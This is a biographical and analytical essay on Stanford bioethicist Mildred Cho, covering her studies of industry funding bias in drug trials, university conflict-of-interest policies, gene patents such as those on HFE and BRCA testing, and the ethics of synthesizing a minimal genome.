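# Mildred Cho: a career from pharmacology to bioethics and the ethics of medical AI

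## Education, appointments and the field Cho entered

Mildred K. Cho is a bioethicist at Stanford University who trained first in biology and pharmacology. Bioethics is the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. Cho has worked mostly in empirical bioethics, the branch that uses surveys, interviews, document analysis or experiments to find out what people and institutions do. For example, an empirical bioethicist is more likely to count the professors who take drug company money and read their universities' rules on it than to ask, as a philosopher might, whether they ought to take it.

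Stanford University lists her interests as ethical and social issues in genetic research, the effects of gene patents on testing and research, ties between universities and industry, and the use of artificial intelligence to analyze genomic and medical data. The genetics topics belong to a field called ELSI (the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics and genomics), which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds. Industry ties matter because they can create conflicts of interest, in which a second interest, often money, could bias a professional judgement. Her work on artificial intelligence mostly concerns machine learning, the building of software that finds patterns in existing data and applies them to new cases.

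### From the laboratory to health policy

Cho earned a bachelor's degree in biology from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1984 and a doctorate from Stanford's Department of Pharmacology in 1992, according to an older, undated biography, Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics' *Mildred K. Cho, PhD*. She then retrained in health policy as a Pew Fellow at both the Institute for Health Policy Studies at the University of California, San Francisco, and the Center for Health Care Evaluation at the Palo Alto VA, part of the federal health system for veterans. Before Stanford hired her, she was an assistant professor of bioethics at the University of Pennsylvania, where she belonged to the Center for Bioethics and the Department of Molecular and Cellular Engineering.

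Pharmacology is the study of how drugs and other chemicals act on living things. A doctorate in it teaches how to design controlled experiments, measure how a response changes with dose, and judge whether a reported effect comes from the drug. Health policy deals with systems of care, including who pays for them, who regulates them, which patients get a treatment, and whether it helps those patients outside the laboratory. Researchers in the field use surveys, medical and insurance records, and comparisons between programs. Someone trained in both fields can assess the science of a drug trial and also ask who paid for it, roughly as Cho later did in her studies of industry-sponsored drug research.

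The subject of Cho's doctoral research is harder to establish, but *Evidence for myoblast-extrinsic regulation of slow myosin heavy chain expression* (1993) probably came from it. Its first author is an "M Cho" of Stanford's Department of Pharmacology, and the co-authors are S. G. Webster and H. M. Blau. Human muscle contains fast and slow fibers, and the slow ones make their own version of myosin heavy chain, a protein that drives contraction. The share of slow fibers reached at most 75% in the first trimester, fell to about 3% by the middle of pregnancy as new fibers formed, and settled at around 50% from week 30 into adulthood.

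The team tested whether myoblasts, the precursor cells that fuse into muscle fibers, come in separate inherited lines, some destined to form slow fibers, or are alike in this respect, with their surroundings determining which fibers become slow. They took muscle from six stages of development, from week 7 of gestation to adulthood, and grew 2,119 clones, each descended from a single myoblast. Every clone made the slow protein once it matured, even those from the stage with hardly any slow fibers, so the team concluded that the surroundings largely control whether fibers make it. However, the clones differed in their patterns of two other versions of the protein, the embryonic and the neonatal, and passed these differences on to their descendants. Cells from the embryonic stage had not acquired the neonatal pattern even after 25 doublings in culture.

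The Cho named on the paper is probably Mildred Cho, since the department and date both fit and one would expect a paper in the year after a doctorate. But Cho is a common surname, the journal printed only an initial, and none of her biographies names a thesis.

The biographies also don't explain why Cho left the laboratory, and two recorded interviews appear from their published descriptions to cover other subjects. Metacast's *Mildred Cho* (2019) is a podcast episode about cheap gene editing and the amateur researchers who call themselves biohackers. In The Greenwall Foundation's video *Bioethics & Mentorship*, she talks about guiding younger scholars.

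### How public money opened the field

Cho's move from pharmacology to bioethics was less odd at the time than it may look now, because for decades after bioethics began to grow faster in the early 1970s, almost nobody entered it with a degree in the subject. Russo reported in *'Bioethicists' Proliferate Despite Undefined Career Track* that most people then working in bioethics had trained in law, medicine, philosophy, religion or sociology, and that degree programs were only starting to change this. Pharmacology was still an unusual background. Arthur Caplan, who headed the Penn center where Cho was an assistant professor, told Russo that the field had gone from "infancy into adolescence".

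By the early 1990s, funding had become available for the work. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces this funding to the planning of the Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The planners knew the history of eugenics, including forced sterilization in the United States and the Holocaust in Europe, and expected that genetic information could lead to stigma and discrimination. In October 1988 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and was the project's first director at NIH, told a press conference that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. NIH issued its first call for research proposals in March 1989.

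ELSI funding was small compared with the cost of sequencing but very large for ethics research. The grants took 3% of the annual budget of NIH's genome center, rising to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other American agency in the project, committed 3% after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. By September 1991 the NIH center had funded 25 research grants and ten national conferences. In June 1993 Congress made the practice law, requiring the center to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on ethical and legal issues, which expressly included patents. By the end of fiscal year 1999 NIH had spent more than $58 million on the program and the Department of Energy another $18.2 million.

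These dates sit close to Cho's own. The first call went out three years before her doctorate, and the law passed the year after it. In 1990 NIH had invited proposals in nine areas, one of which was commercialization, including property rights and access to data and materials. A young scientist who wanted to study gene patents could thus apply to the institution that paid for the genetics. (ELSI and bioethics overlap without being the same thing. Dolan and her co-authors argue that ELSI research has its own objects and purposes, and it often takes place alongside large scientific projects or inside them.)

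The kind of grant available probably mattered too. A planning group that reviewed the ELSI portfolio in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses, and suspected that the cause was NIH's standard project grant, the R01. That grant suits an investigator with a hypothesis, a method and a sample better than a philosopher writing a book. Cho had the kind of training the R01 favored, but its effect on her career is an inference from the program's structure, since she has not described her career in those terms.

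Dolan and colleagues devote much of their history to the problems caused by the ELSI program's dependence on a scientific agency. They examine what they call the "ELSI hypothesis", the idea that reserving money for ethics inside the genome project's own budget was the best way to get informed policy. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioral genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the program's working group, resigned over what she saw as interference with its budget and positions. The sociologist Troy Duster, who stood in for her, urged that the group become independent of the genome center and asked why ethics should get 5% and mapping 95%: "What about 50:50?" Collins denied stopping the group from speaking and replied that it had to accept some limits because it was not a free-standing commission.

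An outside review that December found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. Its remaining members resigned, and by 1997 its policy work had ended. In 2003 an advisory panel proposed that ELSI researchers should produce knowledge and that an office of the genome institute should turn it into policy. This meant that researchers had steady support for their studies but a weaker claim to decide what policies should follow from them.

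Cho and her co-authors are not neutral, because the genome institute funds the center that Cho co-directs and where Dolan works. It would have been awkward for them to conclude that the arrangement was hopeless. But they report the quarrels of 1996 in detail and include the parts that embarrass the institute, which makes their account easier to trust.

### Posts at Stanford

The biographies of Cho published by Stanford and by organizations that have hosted or honored her don't give the year she arrived at Stanford. She must have arrived between 1992, when she finished her doctorate, and 2003, when she became associate director of the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics. Her fellowship and the Penn post must also fall within that period. The 2003 date is weakly supported because it comes from Coursalytics' *Mildred Cho*, a commercial directory's copy of her university profile. The older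 Stanford biography lists her as both associate director and an associate professor of pediatrics, so she became a full professor after she became associate director.

The SXSW festival's speaker page, *Mildred Cho*, introduces her as a full professor, but its list of "current research projects" repeats, almost word for word, one from her years as an associate professor. The list includes studies of breast cancer gene tests and of gene patents but omits her later work on artificial intelligence.

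In 2026 Cho is a research professor with a joint appointment, in pediatrics through the ethics center (GCBE) and in medicine through the division of Primary Care and Population Health. The faculty listing and GCBE's *Publications* page agree on this, but a Stanford Medicine staff list places the second half of the appointment in General Medical Disciplines. Her associate directorship is less certain. The Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics' *Center Leadership*, which predates the center's 2026 name change, lists her as Associate Director of Research, while the newer *Publications* page lists only the professorship.

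She has also run several federally funded programs, including the Center for Integration of Research on Genetics and Ethics (CIRGE). In 2022 the Greenwall Foundation, a funder of bioethics research, described her as CIRGE's principal investigator, the scientist who answers to the funder for a grant. The year she took charge is also missing from the biographies. By 2022 she was also co-director of the Center for ELSI Resources and Analysis (CERA), which began with a $7.1 million award from the genome institute in August 2019. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to develop central repository for biomedical ethics* (2019) described CERA's main aim as an online library of studies, legal briefings and news stories, which Stanford would build with Columbia University. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics expands initiatives for ethics in genetics research* (2025) reported a further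 $9.4 million over five years, with the Hastings Center and Case Western Reserve University joining as partners.

According to NIH award records for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in ScienceDex's *Mildred K. Cho*, Cho leads two awards and is a co-investigator on a third, none of which carries CIRGE's name. The two she leads are a $1.8 million award for the ELSI resource center and a $297,400 award for Stanford's training program in ELSI research. The third, worth $533,600, is meant to produce guidance on the validity of health care datasets for artificial intelligence.

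Her newest papers are still largely about research ethics. One, in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2026, responds to a proposal by Susan Wolf and colleagues for handling ethical problems in very large scientific teams. Cho objects that the proposal is limited to traditional issues such as authorship and data sharing, and that it describes a big team as many similar groups at research institutions, which narrows the questions it can address. The other, a 2026 review article, makes the case for involving communities in genomic research, on the grounds that genetics has a history of injustice and that study participants have lacked diversity.

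The older university biography lists her on national advisory boards for the genome institute and for the public policy directorate of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. She has also sat on the editorial board of the journal *Genetics in Medicine*, according to ACMG's *Mildred Cho*, a speaker biography from a medical genetics meeting. The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, elected her a fellow in a class of 24, and its *Hastings Center Welcomes 24 New Fellows* puts the whole fellowship at a little over 200 people. In 2022 the Greenwall Foundation gave her its first Bernard Lo, MD Award in Bioethics, worth $25,000, for mentoring people from undergraduates to junior faculty rather than for a particular finding. The chair of the award committee singled out her support for women and people of color and quoted a colleague's view that she had "literally changed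 the face of bioethics".

### The center and its ties to industry

The Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics dates from 1989, the year of the first ELSI call. Its *Who We Are* describes a hub for faculty from several disciplines and lists empirical bioethics first among the center's aims. The center was among the first NIH-designated centers of excellence in ELSI research and the first in the field to win a T32, the NIH grant for training young researchers. Its staff study genetics, new technologies, end-of-life care and organ transplantation. More than 350 graduate students and fellows take its research ethics seminar each year. The center also houses the editorial office of the *American Journal of Bioethics*.

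In May 2026 Stanford renamed the center the Laurie J. Girand Center for Biomedical Ethics, after a donor who made a large gift with her husband, Scott McGregor, a retired technology executive. Nearly 40% of Stanford undergraduates have taken classes from the center's faculty in recent years, according to Stanford University's *Transformative gift advances biomedical ethics* (2026). Holly Tabor directs the center, following David Magnus, who held the post for 21 years. Part of the gift will fund seed grants for early research on subjects such as artificial intelligence, genetics and neurotechnology because, Magnus argued, federal and other public funding cannot cover work that must respond to new problems as they appear.

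The gift is also meant to increase collaboration with companies. The center already advises industry inventors, and its faculty have worked with the drug company GSK on research that helped shape GSK's approach to the ethics of artificial intelligence in drug development. Tabor argues that ethicists who work closely with industry can influence a technology while it is still being developed. The announcement does not mention Cho or suggest that GSK influenced anyone's findings. Still, the center now has the kind of relationship with industry that Cho began studying in the 1990s, when she examined how company money affects academic research.

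## Studies of industry money in drug research and universities

Cho did her early work on industry funding with Lisa Bero of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Cho had done part of her health policy training. In 1994 they published a way to measure the quality of drug research, which is needed to determine whether industry funding lowers that quality.

### Scoring a drug study

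The Cho and Bero instrument is a list of 24 questions that a reader answers about a published drug study. The answers are used to score the study's methods, regardless of what it found about the drug. Cho and Bero later used the instrument for randomized trials, non-randomized experiments and observational studies.

A later review of Botox as a treatment for a neck-muscle disorder, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the duration of clinical effect of onabotulinumtoxinA*, describes how a modified version is scored. Most questions are answered "yes", "partial" or "no", worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and the total ranges from 0 to 45. Because the score is only useful if different readers rate the same article similarly, two researchers on the review compared their scores for each article. They averaged scores that were within two points of each other and otherwise discussed the article until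 they agreed.

Agreement between readers doesn't prove that the total score measures quality, because good answers elsewhere can make up for a serious flaw such as poor randomization. In the modified version, a question that doesn't apply also scores zero, which lowers the maximum score for some kinds of study.

### The 1996 study of symposium articles

In 1996 Cho and Bero used the instrument on symposium proceedings, collections of meeting papers that medical journals publish alongside their ordinary articles. They sampled at random from 625 symposia and matched the symposium articles with articles from the same journals' regular issues. They counted an article as company-supported if it acknowledged funding or drugs from a drug company or had an author who worked for one.

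Mean quality scores were similar for articles with and without company support, but outcomes favored the drug of interest in 39 of 40 articles with company support (98%), compared with 89 of 112 without it (79%).

Industry-funded drug research can be carefully done and still mislead, so a doctor can't avoid the problem just by checking the methods section and ignoring the bad trials. For example, a company might test its new drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the drug they already prescribe. The trial can be randomized, blinded and correctly analyzed, and will score well for quality even though the company chose the comparison that suits it. Or the company might run four sound trials and publish only the two with favorable results. Both articles would deserve their high scores, but a reader who has only those two will still overrate the drug.

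The 1996 figures can't show that any of this happened. The study was cross-sectional, so Cho and Bero compared existing articles about different drugs and had no control over who funded what. Companies may put their money into drugs that already look promising, which would explain some of the gap without any bias. The sample included only published articles, so it couldn't show what had gone unpublished. It was also small enough that if two more of the 40 supported articles had gone against the drug, the difference would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison of quality used a different set of numbers, with 50 supported and 77 unsupported articles.

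### What later reviews found

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies, and it found the same pattern. Bero was a co-author, so the review is not fully independent of the earlier work. Sponsored studies reported favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The 1996 percentages give a ratio of about 1.23. Only four of the papers covered harms, too few to draw a conclusion.

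Like Cho and Bero, they found that the methods of sponsored studies were no worse than those of other studies. Sponsored and unsponsored studies did not differ in how they randomized patients, concealed treatment assignments or followed patients up, and sponsored studies more often reported satisfactory blinding. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often, so some of the bias probably lies in how authors interpret their data.

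(Readers may meet a much larger number. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, gives the efficacy result as "about 30 times more likely". This must be a slip for roughly 30 percent.)

At that workshop Bero described a "cycle of bias" with four places where a sponsor can influence research: the choice of question, the methods, the conduct of the study, and publication. On the choice of question, one analysis found that Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. On publication, Bero and her collaborators compared a company's internal documents with the medical literature on gabapentin, a drug used for nerve pain. Of 19 company-sponsored trials, seven were never published, and some of the published ones reported a statistically significant outcome in place of the one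 the researchers had planned to report.

None of this rules out that companies simply back better drugs. The economist Tamar Oostrom tested that directly in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), collecting double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which researchers with different funders had compared the same drugs. For example, Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials of Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials that had other funding.

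Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without that involvement (0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35). Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker ones. A raw comparison like the one from 1996 combines these three effects, so the gap between 98% and 79% is poor evidence of the bias's size, even if it showed the right direction.

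Selective publication explained most of the effect. Trials with different funders were similar in length, dose, enrollment and type of patient, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other transparency measures began around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole change. The sample covers only psychiatric drugs, and Oostrom may have missed some differences in trial design.

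If industry money biases the evidence mainly by affecting which trials get published, tools that score articles one at a time will miss the problem, however good their questions are. Bero complained in 2017 that no standard tool for judging drug and device studies included industry sponsorship as a risk of bias (Medical Xpress, 2017). Adding it would at least warn readers, but it wouldn't tell them how far to discount a result. Searching for unpublished trials would probably do more good.

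Contrary to what one might expect, animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, found larger benefits when they had no industry money, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. The industry-sponsored studies still drew favorable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), although a difference of that size could be chance.

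Recent clinical trials with industry funding, like older ones, mostly favor the sponsor's product. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with at least some company money. Results favored the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Favorable results may well attract citations, so these rates are probably higher than for trials in general.

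### University policies in 2000

Universities' rules for their own researchers matter more if careful reading can't protect people from a sponsor's influence. For *Policies on faculty conflicts of interest at US universities* (2000), Cho and colleagues contacted the 100 US institutions with the most NIH funding in 1998, obtained policies from 89, and analyzed the content of each.

| Provision | Policies | Share of 89 |
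|---|---|---|
| Disclosure required from all faculty | 49 | 55% |
| Disclosure required only from principal investigators or those conducting research | 40 | 45% |
| Limits on faculty's financial interests in companies sponsoring their research | 17 | 19% |
| Limits on how long publication may be delayed | 11 | 12% |
| Students barred from work sponsored by a company in which their mentor has a financial interest | 4 | 4% |

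Every policy required disclosure from somebody, but few specified what professors were forbidden to do. The figure for students is the most striking, because a student whose mentor owns stock in the sponsor would find it hard to report an unwelcome result.

These counts cover only written rules, which can differ from practice. A university may have a strict limit on stock that it never enforces, or no stated limit but a committee that regularly orders professors to sell their stock.

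Other surveys that year found similar gaps. UCSF (2000) reported that the policies at the ten medical schools with the most NIH money all required faculty to disclose financial interests but had numerous "loopholes". When *JAMA* published Cho's study, its editor, Catherine DeAngelis, wrote that research by investigators with a financial stake was "lower in quality" and more likely to favor the sponsor, according to Scientific American's *Academic Credibility vs. Industry Cash*. Cho and Bero's 1996 comparison doesn't support the claim about quality.

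### Common rules or local judgement

Cho and her co-authors wanted universities to agree on clear, specific rules. They argued that wide variation in policies confuses companies looking for academic partners and may lead universities to compete for sponsors by relaxing their standards. For example, a university that insists on prompt publication could lose a contract to one that allows long delays. Stricter rules at one university wouldn't solve this problem, which is why they wanted common rules. The study didn't measure whether universities were competing in this way.

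There is also a reasonable case for local judgement, and UCSF was its best example. A campus panel had met monthly since 1980 to review researchers' disclosures, and by 2000 it had 17 members, including two from the public. *Growing number of financial ties between academic researchers and private industry* (Gordon, 2000) describes Elizabeth Boyd and Bero's study of the panel's records. The ties ranged from a $250 speaking fee to more than $1 million in stock, and it is hard to write one rule that treats them all sensibly. The panel could not impose conditions itself, but it could advise the university to make a researcher disclose a tie in every talk and publication, sell stock, or step down as head of the study. It recommended selling stock, leaving a management post or something similar in 26% of cases, and the university followed its advice in all but one case.

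But UCSF was unusual, and Boyd and Bero themselves called for consistent definitions and management strategies. Bero had chaired the panel since September 1999, so she was likely to think well of it. Local judgement also depends on a university being willing to act against its own financial interest. In a 2008 editorial on medical schools' policies, quoted in Medical News Today's *Conflict Of Interest Policies In U.S. Medical Schools Show Disparity*, David Rothman of Columbia University questioned whether that was realistic when patent licenses were bringing academic research centers close to $2 billion a year. His concern is reasonable, and an advisory panel drawn mostly from the university's own staff doesn't fully address it.

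Several of the ten medical schools with the most NIH funding helped draft common conflict-of-interest guidelines and submitted them to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), according to Psychiatric News' *Medical Schools Beef Up Conflict-of-Interest Policies*. American Medical News' *Medical schools strengthen conflict-of-interest policies* (2004) reported that about 95% of US medical schools that train MDs had standards on financial conflicts in clinical trials by 2004. The article traced the effort to the deaths of several trial participants, so Cho's study was at most one influence among several.

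### Federal rules since 1995

In 1995, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first regulated financial conflicts of interest in the research it funds. Researchers had to tell their institutions about relevant interests above $10,000. *A national survey of policies on disclosure of conflicts of interest* explains that institutions had to report conflicts to the funding agency but could manage them internally, and that the regulations did not specify how. This allowed the variation that Cho found.

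HHS revised the rule in 2011 and gave institutions until August 2012 to comply. The revision lowered the threshold to $5,000, widened the range of relationships that researchers must disclose and required institutions to report more about the conflicts they identify. Researchers therefore disclose more than they did in 2000, but the university still largely decides what to do about a conflict.

AAMC (2020) argued that the revision's costs outweighed its benefits. Implementing it cost 72 institutions nearly $23 million. At 53 institutions, the number of disclosed interests rose from 53,095 to 63,752 in a year, while the average share that reviewers judged to be conflicts fell from 4.5% to 1.6%. In 2019, 20 institutions carried out 89 retrospective reviews of research for bias and found none.

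AAMC represents the schools that pay for compliance, and some of its evidence is weaker than it appears. Its figure for annual running costs fell slightly, from $329,669 before the change to $315,392 a year after it, which fits poorly with its complaint of a lasting burden. The institutions conducted the bias reviews themselves. A count of reported conflicts also omits deals that researchers turned down to avoid disclosing them. Still, if most of the extra disclosures concern harmless interests, a lower threshold is a poor substitute for rules about the serious ones.

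Requirements also still differ between federal agencies, according to the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025). The report's committee offered policymakers options for simplifying the rules instead of a single recommendation, as *Simplify Research Regulations* in Issues in Science and Technology explains.

In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a rewrite of the government-wide grant rules, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). The proposal's conflict-of-interest clause would add a disclosure about employees who worked on a grant application, according to the American Council on Education (2026). The HHS rule is a separate regulation, and in late November 2026 Harvard Medical School listed no revision of it among the immediate changes or pending proposals that its researchers should watch.

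## Gene patents, synthetic genomes and advice to researchers

In the late 1990s, Cho began to study how patents and licenses were affecting genetic testing, at the University of Pennsylvania with Jon Merz, a colleague who knew intellectual property. In a 2006 talk to a federal advisory committee, *Data and Analysis of the Impact of DNA-based Patents on Access*, Cho credited the idea to Debra Leonard, who ran a genetic testing laboratory. Leonard had walked over to the bioethics center with one of the letters that patent holders were sending to laboratories and told Cho and Merz, "You have to study this."

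### How a patent on a gene controls a test

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. Its claims define what the owner controls. Patents on human genes commonly claimed the DNA molecule, once isolated from the body, and methods of detecting changes in its sequence.

It is hard to test a gene without infringing claims like these. To look for a mutation, technicians typically extract DNA from a patient's blood, make many copies of the relevant stretch and compare its sequence with the normal one. The copying produces the claimed molecule, and the comparison uses the claimed method. Cook-Deegan and Niehaus (2014) explain in *After Myriad* that such claims appeared to cover any way of reading the gene, so a laboratory couldn't avoid them by buying a better machine. A drug company blocked by a rival's patent can look for another chemical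 that treats the same disease, but a woman who may have inherited a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, needs that particular gene tested.

Myriad Genetics, for example, held patents on BRCA1 and the related gene BRCA2. Nine US laboratories that had offered BRCA testing stopped offering it, leaving Myriad as the only commercial provider in the country. By the end of 2013, Myriad had performed more than a million tests and earned over $2.8 billion from them.

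### The hemochromatosis study

Hereditary hemochromatosis causes iron to build up gradually in the body. It affects about one in 200 to 300 people of northern European descent, and doctors can prevent the harm if they find the disease early. Two mutations in the HFE gene account for up to 85% of cases, which made the HFE test a candidate for screening whole populations and potentially a large business.

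In *Diagnostic testing fails the test* (*Nature*, 2002), Merz, Kriss and colleagues, including Leonard and Cho, traced the ownership of the test. Mercator Genetics spent about $10 million developing its gene-finding method and discovering the link between HFE and the disease, and it received the first US patents on testing for the two mutations in early 1998. Mercator then went out of business, and its patents passed to Progenitor, which gave SmithKline Beecham Clinical Laboratories the exclusive right to clinical testing for an up-front payment and guaranteed fees worth about $3 million.

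That summer SmithKline began writing to other laboratories. It offered to let an academic laboratory continue testing for $25,000 up front and asked five to ten times as much from commercial ones, plus a royalty of up to $20 per test.

Antigone Kriss interviewed laboratory staff by telephone in July and August 1999. The team had identified 128 laboratories that offered the test or seemed able to, and 119 (93%) took part. Fifty-eight were performing the test. Another 31 (26%) had never developed it, and five (4%) had stopped offering it. Of those 36 laboratories, 22 called the patents "the reason" and ten called them one of several reasons.

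Merz and colleagues summarize this as 30% of laboratories giving up the test, or never developing it, in light of the exclusive license. Four of the 36 didn't mention the patents, so the share that blamed them was 27%. Merz and colleagues also don't explain the remaining 25 laboratories, which were neither performing the test nor among the 36.

The timing of the laboratories' decisions is harder to interpret. Laboratories that adopted the test did so an average of 14 months after the gene's discovery was published in August 1996. Thirty-five of the 58 were offering it before the first patent issued, and fewer took it up afterward. The patents may have discouraged other laboratories, or most of those with enough patients to justify the test may already have had it. Merz and colleagues admit that they can't tell which, and that hindsight or the wording of their questions may have biased the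 answers. Yet they write that their data "demonstrate" that the patents inhibited adoption, which is too strong.

They have better evidence that laboratories didn't need a patent to turn the discovery into a test. In her 2006 talk, Cho contrasted the 14 months with drug development, which she said would take "more like 14 years". A drug company must pay for long trials before it can sell anything, and it wants protection from copying while it recovers the cost. A hospital laboratory that reads about a new gene can set up a test with equipment it already owns.

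Without the prospect of a patent, though, Mercator's investors might not have funded the search for the gene, and the discovery might have come later. Merz and colleagues concede this and instead criticize the exclusive license. They suggest that a patent owner could license every laboratory that wanted to run the test, for a reasonable royalty. Even modest royalties add up, however. One laboratory director offered a panel of tests for several diseases more common among Ashkenazi Jews at a cost of about $100, and royalties came to about a fifth of that.

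Access to the test ended up less restricted than the 1998 letters had suggested. Quest Diagnostics bought SmithKline's laboratories in 1999 and did not enforce the license. Bio-Rad Laboratories, which had acquired the patents, took over the testing license in October 2000 and began selling a test kit to other laboratories the next year. A laboratory could still pay to use its own method, but the terms made the kit cheaper. SmithKline's exclusive license therefore didn't produce a single national provider like Myriad, although Cho said in 2006, without giving a number, that more laboratories had dropped the test after the survey.

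### The 2001 survey of laboratory directors

The hemochromatosis test was only one example, and its ownership was unusually complicated, so Cho, Merz, Leonard and others also asked about genetic tests in general. Between July and September 2001 they tried to reach the director of every US laboratory that belonged to the Association for Molecular Pathology or appeared in a public directory of genetic tests. They interviewed 132 of 211 directors (63%) and excluded ten whose laboratories did no DNA-based testing. They published the results in 2003.

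Of the 122 remaining directors, 25% said a patent or license had made them stop performing a test, and 53% said they had decided against developing or performing a new one for that reason. The 25% is much higher than the 4% in the hemochromatosis study mainly because it covers any test. Even if none of the directors whom the team failed to interview had decided against a new test because of a patent or license, about 65 of the 211, or roughly three in ten, would still have done so.

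The affected directors named 12 tests that many laboratories performed, including those for BRCA1, fragile X syndrome and Canavan disease, a fatal brain disorder. The team found 22 relevant patents. Universities or research institutes held 15 of them, and 13 of the 22 came from federally funded research. Cho's interviews with patent holders suggest why university ownership didn't make the tests more widely available. Nonprofit institutions patented only a small share of their discoveries but tended to license those to a single company, while for-profit firms patented nearly everything and tended not to license exclusively. The universities whose conflict-of-interest policies Cho had found permissive also seem to have helped create monopolies on tests.

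Most directors thought that patents had raised costs, reduced access and discouraged the sharing of information, but had little effect on the quality of testing. Their answers may be accurate, but they deserve some caution because patent holders were demanding money from the directors, who had little reason to play down the harm. Leonard, a co-investigator, also directed a laboratory that had received the letters.

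The larger gap is that neither survey followed patients. If a laboratory stops offering a test and sends its samples to a licensed competitor, the patient may never notice. Cho told the committee in 2006 that her team didn't know whether fewer people were getting tested or people were paying more. The surveys are good evidence that patents changed what laboratories did, but much weaker evidence that patients suffered as a result.

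### Other evidence and the *Myriad* ruling

Liddicoat, Liddell and colleagues (2019), in *Continental drift?*, compare Cho's 53% with more reassuring results from other US studies. Some found that patents rarely hampered academic or commercial research, and another found a positive correlation between DNA patents and investment in research and development. These results can all be true. A scientist who studies a patented gene in a university laboratory is probably not worth suing, whereas a clinical laboratory advertises its tests, bills for them and takes customers from the license holder. In 2006 Cho knew of no other studies that had measured patents' effect on clinical practice.

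The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society (SACGHS), which had heard Cho's talk, published *Gene Patents and Licensing Practices and Their Impact on Patient Access* in 2010. The report drew on case studies of testing for ten conditions. The committee found that patents didn't appear necessary for genetic research or for developing tests, and that patent owners had used them to clear existing tests from the market. It also found that some patients couldn't get tested because the only provider didn't accept their insurance, particularly Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Where a patent owner allowed only one provider, patients couldn't get an independent second opinion. Three committee members dissented.

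Hemochromatosis does not fit the committee's view of research well. Cook-Deegan, who led the team that wrote the case studies, and Niehaus write that private firms had discovered only two of the dozens of genes in them, HFE and BRCA1. Patents may therefore have mattered more to the discovery of HFE than to the discovery of most disease genes.

In May 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Public Patent Foundation sued Myriad over its gene patents on behalf of 20 plaintiffs, including patients, doctors and laboratory directors. Many of Cho's respondents had been members of the lead plaintiff, the Association for Molecular Pathology. A district judge threw out all fifteen challenged claims in 2010, and an appeals court restored the nine on DNA molecules by two votes to one.

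On June 13, 2013, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that isolating a naturally occurring stretch of DNA does not make it patentable. It allowed patents on complementary DNA, a laboratory-made version that leaves out the noncoding stretches in the natural gene. A year earlier, in *Mayo v. Prometheus*, the Court had struck down a patent on adjusting a drug's dose by measuring its breakdown products. That ruling also undermined many patent claims on methods of genetic diagnosis.

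Two companies announced BRCA tests on the day of the *Myriad* ruling, and others followed. Early price differences could be small. In 2014 Myriad charged $575 to test for the three BRCA mutations most common among Ashkenazi Jews, and its competitor Ambry Genetics charged $500.

Liddicoat and colleagues say that the problems reported in surveys like Cho's helped motivate the lawsuit. But the Court decided the case on whether isolated DNA is a product of nature. Survey results don't bear on that question, so the ruling would presumably have been the same if 5% of directors had reported trouble instead of 53%.

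European law, unlike American law, still allows patents on isolated genes. The share of European laboratories that had avoided performing a test because of a patent rose from 7% in 2008 to 15% in 2017, and among nonprofit laboratories it rose from 4% to 14%. Only about 20% of the laboratories that received the 2017 survey completed it, so the rise is uncertain. Liddicoat and colleagues advised watching the problem rather than copying American law.

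In 2003, Cho's team wrote that the effects of patents on patients' access and on the cost and quality of tests were still unknown. In 2025, ELSIhub's *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* still described the evidence on those effects as accumulating.

### The ethics of a minimal genome

During the same years Cho also worked on synthetic genomes, a technology that didn't yet exist. A minimal genome is the smallest set of genes an organism needs to live and reproduce. In December 1999 a team of microbiologists reported in *Science* that the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* needed perhaps 265 to 350 of its roughly 480 protein-coding genes. If someone could build such a genome from chemicals, they might be able to create an organism knowing only its DNA sequence.

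In *Ethical Considerations in Synthesizing a Minimal Genome*, published in the same issue, Cho, Magnus and colleagues (1999) considered whether anyone should make such a genome. They expected the first practical benefits to come from engineering microbes, and they concluded that the work broke no fundamental moral rule. They saw the complaint that scientists would be "playing God" as a reason for care but not for a ban. They were more concerned about how people might use the technology. A new organism could harm the environment if it escaped, someone could design one as a weapon, and a patent on a minimal genome could give one owner control of a tool that many researchers needed.

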